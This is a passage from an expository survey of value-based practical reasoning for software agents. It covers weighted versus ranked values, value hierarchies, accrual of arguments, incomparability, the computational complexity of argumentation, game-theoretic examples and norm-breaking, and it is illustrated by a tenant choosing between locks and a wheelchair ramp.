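A designer who uses weights assumes that security and equality trade off at a fixed rate, so enough of one always makes up for a loss of the other. The care robot's squared-shortfall rule also allows trade-offs, but the rate changes with how well each value is satisfied. The choice of goal can depend on small differences in the weights. If the two weights add up to 1, the ramp wins only while the weight of security is below about 0.54, so a designer who is unsure whether that weight should be 0.50 or 0.55 can't tell which goal the agent should choose.

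Weights can also vary with the situation. *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (2024) describes an agent that gives health 0.6 and privacy 0.4 during a pandemic, and reverses these weights in normal times. If Nina gave security 0.6 after a run of burglaries, the locks would score 0.28 and the ramp 0.20. If she gave it 0.4 in a quiet year, the locks would score 0.12 and the ramp 0.30.

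A strict ranking requires less information, because Nina only has to say which value matters more. In an example from *Value-based Practical Reasoning* (2022), a robot ranks its safety above its good condition, and its good condition above privacy. Crossing the road away from the crosswalk demotes safety and getting wet demotes good condition, so the robot should get wet rather than leave the crosswalk. But a strict ranking has the same drawback for Nina as for the house-buying agent that put costs first. If she ranks security above equality, she has to choose the locks even if they promote security by 0.01 and demote equality by 0.9.

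Ordinary weights can't reproduce a strict ranking if the degrees can be arbitrarily small, because a large enough gain in equality would outweigh a tiny gain in security. *Integrating Quantitative and Qualitative Reasoning for Value Alignment* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by using hyperreal numbers, some of which are larger than every ordinary number. If security has a weight of ω, one of these larger numbers, and equality has a weight of 1, the locks score 0.6ω − 0.2 and the ramp scores 0.5. The locks would still score higher if their degree for security were 0.01 instead of 0.6. Two values that the agent may trade against each other can still have ordinary weights, so one agent can use both strict ranking and weighted trade-offs.

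An agent that hasn't ranked its values can't choose between the locks and the ramp, but it can still reject some goals. Suppose hallway cameras would promote security by 0.3 and demote equality by 0.4. The locks are better on both values, so the agent can reject the cameras without a ranking.

### Values and norms in a graded agent

In 2020, Szabo, Such and Criado added values to a BDI agent that already reasoned about norms. *Paper by Jason Szabo on importance of values and norms* (2020), from the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI, explains that they did this because societies often protect their values through norms, so an agent should be able to reason about norms in a way that fits those values.

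The design builds on the graded BDI model, which Casali, Godo and Sierra (2009) describe as a set of separate stores, or contexts, each with its own logic. Rules pass information between them. With norms and values included, the agent stores:

- beliefs, with the degree to which it takes each one to be true
- desires, with a positive degree for what it wants and a negative degree for what it rejects
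- intentions, with a degree that balances the benefit of reaching a goal against the cost
- norms, which it can pick up as it goes along instead of having them built in
- values, with statements of the form promote(v, γ, d) and demote(v, γ, d), where d is the degree to which γ promotes or demotes the value v

Nina's agent would store promote(security, locks, 0.6), demote(equality, locks, 0.2) and promote(equality, ramp, 0.5). Promotion and demotion are separate statements, so one goal can do both to the same value. A double lock, for example, promotes security by keeping burglars out and demotes it by slowing an escape. Szabo, Such and Criado mention that a designer could rule this out by requiring one of the two degrees to be zero. The designer would then have to decide the net effect in advance, which would hide the reason against the lock.

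Values and norms can then influence an intention through the desire behind it. Suppose a new regulation obliges the association to provide step-free access. The agent can turn this obligation into a positive desire for the ramp, and the ramp's contribution to equality is a further reason to want it. The ramp may still not become an intention if it costs far more than the locks. If the regulation instead required identical door handles, which served none of the agent's stored values, the norm itself would be the only reason to comply. An agent without a store of values couldn't distinguish an obligation like this from the obligation to provide step-free access.

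### Teze and colleagues' hierarchy of values

Juan Teze and colleagues (2019) designed an agent that needs only a partial order of values. Their paper shares its main title, *Practical Reasoning Using Values*, with an earlier one by van der Weide and colleagues, but uses a different method. The agent first uses arguments to decide which actions are possible, then finds plans that reach a given goal, and finally compares the plans by the values they promote.

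Their example is a policymaker who wants to raise farmers' incomes in a dry region and has three possible actions.

| Action | Conditions | Effects | Values promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidise fertiliser | Low incomes and wages, high crop prices | High incomes and wages, poor water quality | Economic development, workers' well-being |
| Control fertiliser use | Poor water quality, supervised use of fertiliser | Good water quality | Environmental protection |
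| Modernise irrigation | Low incomes, dry area, good water quality | High incomes | Economic development |

The policymaker has conflicting arguments about whether anyone supervises the use of fertiliser. Low spending on training suggests that nobody does, while monthly inspections in an area with little rain suggest that somebody does. The policymaker accepts the second argument because it uses more specific information, and can therefore subsidise fertiliser and then control its use. Teze and colleagues compare this plan with modernising irrigation. The policymaker ranks environmental protection above economic development and doesn't rank workers' well-being against either.

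Comparing the plans means comparing sets of values, and there are several ways to do this. Two of their criteria for preferring plan P to plan Q are, roughly:

1. Every value that P promotes is at least as important as some value that Q promotes.
2. For every value that Q promotes, P promotes one that is at least as important.

Each criterion also has a condition that rules out ties. The first criterion has an odd consequence. Suppose an agent ranks four values from first to fourth. A plan that promotes the first and second values beats one that promotes the second and third. But if the winning plan also promoted the fourth value, it would lose, because the other plan promotes no value ranked that low. Teze and colleagues find the second criterion more reasonable for an agent that wants to promote as many good values as possible.

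They conclude that the policymaker should choose the fertiliser plan, but they mistakenly credit the first criterion. By their own definitions, that criterion fails because workers' well-being isn't comparable with economic development, the only value that irrigation promotes. The second criterion does select the fertiliser plan.

The comparison also has to assume that the water is good at the start, because modernising irrigation requires good water and the description of the starting situation doesn't include water quality. Both plans are then possible, but the fertiliser plan pollutes the water and cleans it up again. It gets credit for environmental protection although the water ends up no better than before. This happens because the actions list only the values they promote, so the subsidy counts as harmless to the environment. The fertiliser plan would still win without this credit,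 since it also raises wages, but an agent that justified it by environmental protection would be giving a bad reason.

The hierarchy lets the policymaker express fewer preferences. It is a tree with general values above more specific ones. Environmental protection and social well-being are both kinds of general well-being, and economic development and workers' well-being are kinds of social well-being. The agent may directly rank only values that share a parent, and the values below them inherit the ranking. If the policymaker ranks environmental protection above social well-being, environmental protection also ranks above economic development and workers' well-being.

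This saves work but can attribute to people preferences they don't have. Someone may care more about the environment than about social well-being in general, and still put preventing deaths at work first. The formalism can't represent that exception. Teze and colleagues propose their hierarchy to handle values that have no common scale, but it helps only where the agent has ranked two of the more general values. If Nina hasn't ranked security against equality, she can't rank any kind of security against any kind of equality.

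### Whether lesser values add up

Under the second criterion, a plan that promotes only the most important value beats a plan that promotes any number of lesser ones. Value-based argumentation frameworks have the same limitation, because each argument has only one value. Suppose the ramp would also promote comfort, by helping people with prams and heavy shopping, and Nina ranks security first, equality second and comfort third. Her arguments for the ramp from equality and from comfort each attack the argument for the locks, but both attacks fail because security ranks higher. Adding more arguments from equality or comfort would not change the result.

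With weights, the scores for each value a goal promotes are added automatically. Suppose security has a weight of 0.4, equality and comfort have weights of 0.3 each, and the ramp promotes comfort by 0.3. The locks score 0.18. The ramp would score only 0.15 for equality alone or 0.09 for comfort alone, but it scores 0.24 for both, so the two lesser values together outweigh security.

Bench-Capon and Prakken's *Justifying Actions by Accruing Arguments* combines reasons without giving them numbers. An agent has a reason to want an action that would achieve something it wants, and a reason not to want an action that would prevent something it wants. A rule of accrual then merges all the reasons for an action into one argument and all the reasons against it into another. A second rule stops the agent from using only some of the reasons on one side, which matters because reasons don't always strengthen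 each other. Heat and rain may each be a reason not to go running, but rain on a hot day can be welcome.

Their example is a judge who must punish an offender.

| Sentence | Promotes | Demotes |
|---|---|---|
| Prison | Punishment, deterrence, protection of society | Rehabilitation |
| Fine | Punishment, deterrence | Nothing |
| Community service | Punishment, rehabilitation | Deterrence |

Punishment takes priority over everything else because the judge is asking how best to punish. If rehabilitation matters more than deterrence and protection together, community service is better than prison. The judge must then compare community service, which gains rehabilitation but loses deterrence, with the fine, which gains only deterrence. He chooses community service if he thinks its effects are better, and the fine if not.

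Suppose instead that rehabilitation outweighs deterrence and protection separately, but not together. Leaving out punishment, let rehabilitation have an importance of 3 and the other two values 2 each. Prison then scores 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so its benefits outweigh its harm, but the fine scores 2 and is the best sentence. An action is therefore not justified just because the lesser values it promotes together outweigh a greater one, since another action may avoid the conflict.

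Bench-Capon and Prakken leave open how to rank combinations of values. With four values that an action can promote, demote or leave alone, there are 81 combinations, so a designer needs a general principle for ordering them. Counting values also requires them to be distinct. If Nina listed both "equality" and "fair access" as reasons for the ramp, she might be counting one consideration twice.

Their method also finds only the best way to achieve one goal. Once community service wins, the argument for a fine is defeated, even if the judge could impose both and the fine would restore some of the lost deterrence. Nina's locks and ramp would come out of the same budget but serve different goals, so she would have to ask a broader question, such as how best to spend the money.

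### When neither goal is better

If the judge has no preference between community service and the fine, Bench-Capon and Prakken's logic accepts either, and he has to choose by some other means. Nina is in the same position if she can't rank security against equality. Philosophers disagree about whether such cases show that some values are incomparable.

Joseph Raz thinks that two options can be incomparable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good either. He doesn't regard this as a failure of reasoning. Security is a good reason for the locks and equality is a good reason for the ramp, so she can rationally choose either. She has no reason to choose one over the other, so she simply has to make up her mind.

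Ruth Chang argues that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they aren't equal, and she calls such options "on a par". In Nina's case, Chang would start with a very bad ramp, perhaps one to a door that nobody uses. The locks are clearly better than that ramp, so the two are comparable. Chang would then improve the ramp in tiny steps until it is the one Nina is considering. She finds it implausible that one tiny improvement could make two comparable options incomparable. The locks and Nina's ramp must then be comparable too, and if neither is better and they aren't equal, some fourth relation must hold between them.

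The weak point is the assumption about tiny steps. A heap of sand stops being a heap once enough grains are removed, even though no single removal seems to make the difference. Comparability might likewise fade, with no single step at which it stops.

A designer can leave this dispute unsettled but still has to decide what the agent does next. The agent could look for a third goal that serves both values, ask its user, or pick at random. Picking at random is risky if the agent can change its mind. Suppose it has chosen the locks at a discount of $200. It swaps them for the ramp, which is no worse, and then swaps the ramp for the same locks at full price, which are no worse than the ramp. Each swap seemed acceptable, but the agent has lost $200.

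Bratman's account of intention suggests a remedy, since an intention to build the ramp would rule out swapping it for the locks. Chang goes further, holding that people can give themselves a new reason by committing to an option. If security and equality conflicted again the following year, Nina would have no ranking to guide her if she had only intended to build a ramp, but a commitment to equality would give her a reason to favour it again. Bench-Capon and Prakken cite Searle for the related idea that people often rank their values while deciding, not beforehand.

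### How long the reasoning takes

An agent that leaves its values unranked may also need more time to work out which arguments it can accept. An agent with a complete ranking only has to work out what a single audience accepts. Atkinson and Bench-Capon note that if no cycle of attacks involves only one value, this takes polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

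An agent that has not ranked its values can ask whether an argument is acceptable under at least one ranking (subjective acceptance) or under all of them (objective acceptance). *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider, 2011) illustrates both with six arguments about a city development, two each about sustainability, economics and traffic. These three values can be ranked in six ways. Every argument is acceptable under at least one ranking, but only the two about traffic are acceptable under all six.

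Checking every ranking soon becomes impractical because k values have k! rankings. Ten values have 3,628,800, and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Dunne and Bench-Capon proved that subjective acceptance is NP-complete and objective acceptance is co-NP-complete. No known method for either problem is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Kim and colleagues proved that it is hard to decide whether an argument is acceptable to at least one audience (subjectively acceptable) or to all audiences, even if no more than two arguments share a value and only one attack in the whole graph is between arguments with the same value. Dunne had hoped that the limit of two arguments per value would make these problems easy. The proof translates a standard hard problem, choosing true or false for each variable so that a list of conditions is satisfied, into a question about whether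 an argument is subjectively acceptable. Both problems are trivial if every argument has its own value, because every argument is then acceptable to an audience that ranks its value first, and an argument is acceptable to all audiences only if nothing attacks it.

They also found structures for which fast methods exist.

| Structure of the arguments | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| One argument per value | Trivial |
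| At most two arguments per value | Hard in general |
| At most two per value, in two groups with no attacks inside either group | Polynomial time |
| Close to a tree, after linking arguments that share a value as well as those that attack each other | Time proportional to the size of the problem |

The last row depends on the links between arguments that share a value. Dunne showed that both questions can be hard when three arguments share a value, even if the attacks alone form a tree.

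These results describe the worst case, and an agent with only a few values can try every ranking. An agent that has ordered all but the lowest three of its ten values has six rankings to check. If it prefers the same goal under all six, it can act without ordering those three. If it must act before it has checked enough rankings, it can temporarily adopt one complete ranking and use that to decide. But the need for speed doesn't show that the ranking is right, so the agent shouldn't later cite that need as a reason for thinking that security matters more than equality.

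## Choosing goals among agents with different values

Even if Nina has ranked her values, she may not know which goal to choose, because the result may depend on what other people do. Suppose her building has a front door and a back door, and she and her neighbour can each fit a new lock on a different door. If both do, the building is secure. If only Nina does, burglars will use the other door and she will have wasted her money.

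The 2007 Liverpool agents dealt with this by choosing a joint action they liked and arguing for their own part in it. They then had to answer the objection that others might act differently, which required assumptions about what the others believed and valued. In *Taking Account of the Actions of Others in Value-based Reasoning* (2018), Atkinson and Bench-Capon proposed a method that uses only the agent's own values and beliefs:

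1. The agent lists the values it recognises and weights them relative to one of them, such as its own money.
2. For each of its possible actions, it collects all the joint actions that include it.
3. It scores each joint action by multiplying the weight of each value by the extent to which the joint action promotes or demotes it, and adding the results.
4. It picks out the joint action it hopes for, with score u₀, and the worst one, with score u_w.
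5. It calculates the expected utility of its own action for every probability p, from 0 to 1, that it gets the result it hopes for:

EU = p × u₀ + (1 − p) × u_w

Expected utility is the standard measure in economics for choices with uncertain results. The agent doesn't need to predict what each person will do. Ten neighbours with two options each can act in 1,024 ways, but if all that matters is whether most of them lock up, Nina has only two outcomes to consider.

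With more than two outcomes, the formula gives a lower bound, because it treats every disappointment as the worst one. This can make the agent reject a good plan. Suppose a plan has a 50% chance of scoring 10, a 49% chance of scoring 9 and a 1% chance of scoring −100. Its true expected utility is about 8.4, but the formula gives −45, so the agent would rather do nothing.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma with more than one value

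In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting guarantees a player at least 1, so Atkinson and Bench-Capon measure gains and losses relative to 1. Cooperating therefore promotes a player's money by 2 if the other player cooperates and demotes it by 1 if the other defects.

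| What the player values | Both cooperate | Only the other defects | Only the player defects | Both defect | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own money | 2 | −1 | 4 | 0 | Defect |
| Own money, and the other's at half weight | 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 0 | Cooperate if p is below 0.67 |
| The same, and avoiding guilt at full weight | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 0 | Cooperate |

In the second row, a player who cooperates with a defector loses 1 and the defector gains 4, so the outcome is worth −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1 to the cooperator. If the other player cooperates with probability p, the expected utility is 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p for cooperating and 3.5p for defecting. The two are equal when p is about 0.67.

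These results support three kinds of argument. An adviser can say that an action is best whatever the other player does, that it is best if p is above or below some figure, or only that its expected utility is never negative. The player can reply that the adviser has left out a value or given one the wrong weight. Cooperation becomes the better choice for some p once the other player's money has a weight w above 0.25, because cooperating with a defector is worth −1 + 4w. Atkinson and Bench-Capon incorrectly give this threshold as 0.2.

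In the first and third rows, the player needs no assumptions about the other player. In the second, the player must judge whether p is above or below 0.67, and the reasons Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest for this judgment, such as the other being a relative or a teammate, concern the other player. The method therefore reduces what the player must know about the other but doesn't always eliminate it.

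### Comparing the method with experiments

The calculations above are worked examples. Atkinson and Bench-Capon compared the method with real behaviour using the Ultimatum Game, in which one player offers the other a share of some money. If the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A purely self-interested player would accept any offer, but a review of 37 papers found that people offered 40% on average and rejected 16% of offers.

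Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies and published the results in 2001. Atkinson and Bench-Capon gave several of these societies weights for values such as generosity, equality and the players' contentment, and calculated the best offer for each. A low offer is below 35% of the sum, and a fair one is between 35% and 50%.

| Society | Offer the method recommends | Most common offer |
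|---|---|---|
| Lamelara, Indonesia | Equal | 50% |
| Orma, Kenya | Equal | 50% |
| Machiguenga, Peru | Low | Below 25% |
| Ache, Paraguay | Equal | 50% |
| Hadza, Tanzania | Equal, or low if the chance of acceptance is above 0.4 | 50% in a large camp, 20% in a small one |
| Gnau and Au, Papua New Guinea | Fair, or low if the chance of acceptance is above 0.4 | Gnau 40%, Au 30% |

The match is good, but it isn't a severe test of the method, because Atkinson and Bench-Capon chose the weights after reading about the societies. They acknowledge this and suggest using a questionnaire to measure people's values before they play. The Gnau also fit less well than they appear to in the table. They accepted 60% of offers, which is high enough for the method to recommend a low offer, but their most common offer was fair.

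The method also treats all offers as equally likely to be accepted, although people reject low offers more often. The Hadza rejected 43% of offers of 20% or less. A Hadza player who offered 20 out of 100 could therefore expect to keep about 80 × 0.57 = 46, which is less than the 50 kept from an equal offer that was sure to be accepted. Someone who cared only about money might offer half, so an equal offer is weak evidence that a player values equality.

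### Why shared values may not be enough

Agents with the same values can still find it hard to coordinate, because each may wrongly predict what the other will do. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma value the other's money half as much as their own. If each thinks the other has a 90% chance of cooperating, cooperating has an expected utility of 2.8 and defecting 3.15, so both defect. If each thinks the chance is only 20%, cooperating has an expected utility of 1.4 and defecting 0.7, so both cooperate.

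If each agent gave the other's money more than two-thirds the weight of its own, both would cooperate whatever they expected the other to do. Values can therefore help agents coordinate, depending on which values they share and how strongly they hold them. In some cases, even the strongest shared value isn't enough. Every driver may rank safety first, but safety is no reason to prefer the left or the right as long as everyone drives on the same side, so drivers need a norm to choose one.

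### When to break a norm

Designers usually enforce norms either by making forbidden actions impossible or by giving agents rules, often with penalties. Bench-Capon and Modgil, in *Rules are Made to be Broken*, argue that neither is enough, because no designer can foresee every case. They use the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a ban on vehicles in a park. Bollards enforce the ban and protect the people in the park, but they also keep out an ambulance when someone there has a heart attack. A fine would let the ambulance enter but give its driver a reason to stay out. A driver who knows that the ban exists for people's safety can see that obeying it would defeat its purpose.

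Values can also help an agent decide how to break a norm. If a parked car blocks the left-hand lane, a driver who keeps left has to stop, which demotes progress. Crossing into the other lane is sensible if nothing is coming, while mounting the pavement could endanger pedestrians.

An agent that can break norms for good reasons can also break them for bad ones. A driver who ranked his own progress above other people's safety would overtake on a blind bend. Bench-Capon and Modgil therefore require an acceptable value order. They mention a test from earlier work, under which an agent shouldn't rank its own lesser values above other people's more important ones.

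### From the ant's winter store to the state

Their main example is the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. The ant works all summer to store food while the grasshopper sings. In winter the grasshopper asks for food, the ant refuses, and the grasshopper starves. By the test just described, the ant seems wrong to refuse, since it ranks its own pleasure in eating above the grasshopper's life. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest that the refusal could instead promote justice, because the grasshopper knew that winter was coming and relied on the ant's good nature.

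They go on to imagine how the norms might change as such a society became more complex.

| Society | Norms | Values that support them |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers who can only just feed themselves | Everyone must work, and nobody may feed those who didn't | Justice above the life of someone who didn't work |
| The same farmers, with more sympathy | People must feed someone the first time, but not again | Mercy above justice, for a first offence |
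| Landlords who can demand food | Landlords must leave tenants enough to live on and should be generous | Life, then culture, generosity and deference |
| People who trade and lend | People must keep their agreements | Honesty above everything except life |

In the third society, landlords have time for art and science because their tenants feed them. In the fourth, the ant could pay the grasshopper to sing. As agreements multiply and it becomes harder to tell who has broken them, people may pay someone to enforce the norms and eventually support a state through taxes.

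These are thought experiments, and nobody has tested whether real societies developed this way. The values also come partly from the norms they are meant to support. The model includes justice because refusing food would otherwise look selfish, much as the farmer at the river valued progress because his designer wanted him to cross. A value order can also help a norm survive without justifying it. Tenants who value deference will obey their landlords more willingly, but that doesn't show that tenants ought to feed their landlords.

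### Buying a ticket

Winikoff and colleagues' 2026 method makes norms part of the ordinary BDI cycle. The designer specifies whom a norm applies to, what they must or must not do, when, and what happens if they violate it. The norm then becomes a goal in the agent's goal-plan tree, with separate plans for complying with it, violating it, and doing nothing if it doesn't apply. The designer links this goal to the plans it affects and attaches valuings such as speed and cost to each option. Before choosing a plan, the agent can then consider the burden the norm would impose on it.

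In one example, an agent chooses how to travel to work. Anyone who uses public transport must have a ticket or risk a fine. The agent prefers faster options and, among equally fast ones, cheaper ones. If it values sustainability, it treats public transport as one step faster, which makes it equal to driving. The agent also regards the ticket price as spending on the public good and multiplies it by a factor, which is below 1 if the agent values such spending. The costs below are for three agents that value sustainability.

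| Factor for public spending | Ticket | Expected fine | Driving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | Public transport with a ticket |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | Public transport without a ticket |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | Less than 1 | Drive |

The third agent shows how a norm can change the choice of plan. Without the norm, it would have used public transport, which would have seemed free.

Values determine both the adjustment for speed and the factor for the ticket, but the agent has no information about which value the norm serves. It can decide that a fine is worth risking, but it couldn't recognise a case like the ambulance, where obeying the norm defeats the norm's purpose. The model also lists loss of reputation as a consequence of travelling without a ticket, but the rule for comparing options uses only speed and cost, so reputation doesn't affect the choice. Because the adjustment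 for sustainability is a single step, an agent that values sustainability would rather drive than walk, even if its office were nearby.

Winikoff and colleagues ran the example in Jason, a BDI programming language, and their program made the choices in the table. This shows that a designer can build such an agent without modifying the language. They leave tests on larger systems to future work.

### Finding out what a disagreement is about

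So far each agent has decided by itself. *A Dialogue Game Protocol for Multi-Agent Argument over Proposals for Action* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, 2005) sets out rules for two agents to argue about what to do. In the protocol, called PARMA, a speaker states the elements of the extended scheme in order, from the circumstances to the value. The other agent can ask about or deny any element, and the speaker can accept or reject the denial. A public record shows what each agent has said and must defend, whether or not the agent believes it.

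The fifteen types of attack correspond closely to the critical questions, and Atkinson and colleagues specify what would resolve each one. If Nina proposes a stronger lock for the front door, for example, her neighbour could object in any of these ways.

| The neighbour's objection | What it concerns | What could resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| The old lock is still strong | Facts | Examining the lock |
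| The new lock would jam | Effects | A theory of what causes what |
| A new lock wouldn't by itself make the door hard to force | The goal | Logic |
| A door that is hard to force doesn't make tenants more secure | The link to the value | A shared account of security |
| Some tenants couldn't turn the new lock, and equality matters more | The value order | Agreement on which value matters more |

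Without the protocol, Nina might answer the last objection with burglary figures, which wouldn't help if her neighbour already accepts that the lock would prevent burglaries. The protocol also lets an agent deny that a value is worth promoting at all, as Galahad's critics would want to do with national purity. However, Atkinson and colleagues class this as a disagreement about preferences, so Galahad could reply that his preferences are different.

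In one type of attack, an agent accepts the action but not the reasons for it. Suppose Nina proposes a keypad lock because it is hard to force. Her neighbour might support it because tenants with weak hands can use it. She ranks security first and he ranks equality first, but they can agree on the keypad without changing their rankings. Their reasons may still matter later. If the keypad breaks and the only replacements are a strong, stiff lock and a weak one that turns easily, they will disagree. Atkinson and colleagues make a similar point about law, where the reasons for one decision can serve as precedents for later ones.

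Nina and her neighbour could agree on every fact and still disagree about the locks and the ramp, because they rank security and equality differently. PARMA can show that the dispute is about the ranking, but the agents need some other way to resolve it. *A Dialogue Game Protocol for Co-operative Plan Proposals*, by Medellin-Gasque, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, presents a later protocol for agents that must agree on the best plan to carry out together.

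### Whose values count

Bench-Capon and Modgil treat software agents as representatives of people, so an agent should have the values of the person it represents. They also suggest that designers could learn a society's value order from court decisions and from stories with a moral. But these stories can conflict. The parable of the prodigal son has the same structure as the fable of the ant, since the son wastes his inheritance and then asks his father for help. But the father takes him in, so the parable favours mercy, while the fable favours justice. Bench-Capon and Modgil are wary of giving every agent the same value order, because this would impose the designer's moral view and some diversity may be useful.

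If agents with different value orders have to make one decision, they could try to combine the orders. Suppose three tenants must choose between the locks, which promote security, and the ramp, which promotes equality and comfort. Each uses a strict ranking and ignores side effects.

| Tenant | Ranking | Preferred project |
|---|---|---|
| Nina | Security, equality, comfort | Locks |
| Her neighbour | Equality, security, comfort | Ramp |
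| A third tenant | Comfort, security, equality | Ramp |

If the three tenants vote on the projects, the ramp wins by two to one. If they vote on each pair of values instead, Nina and the third tenant put security above equality, and Nina and her neighbour put it above comfort. Security then comes first in the group's order, so the group chooses the locks even though most of its members prefer the ramp.

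Voting on values may not produce a ranking. If the neighbour ranked comfort above security, majorities would prefer security to equality, equality to comfort, and comfort to security. The tenants could keep only the comparisons that everyone agrees on, but in this example there are none.

For a single decision, voting on the projects seems better, because the tenants have to live with the result and needn't agree on the reasons for it. A combined order is more useful for an agent that will make many decisions on their behalf, such as one that manages the repair budget for years. In either case, the result depends on who gets a vote. For example, a wheelchair user who couldn't rent a flat because the building has no ramp isn't a tenant, and so has no vote.
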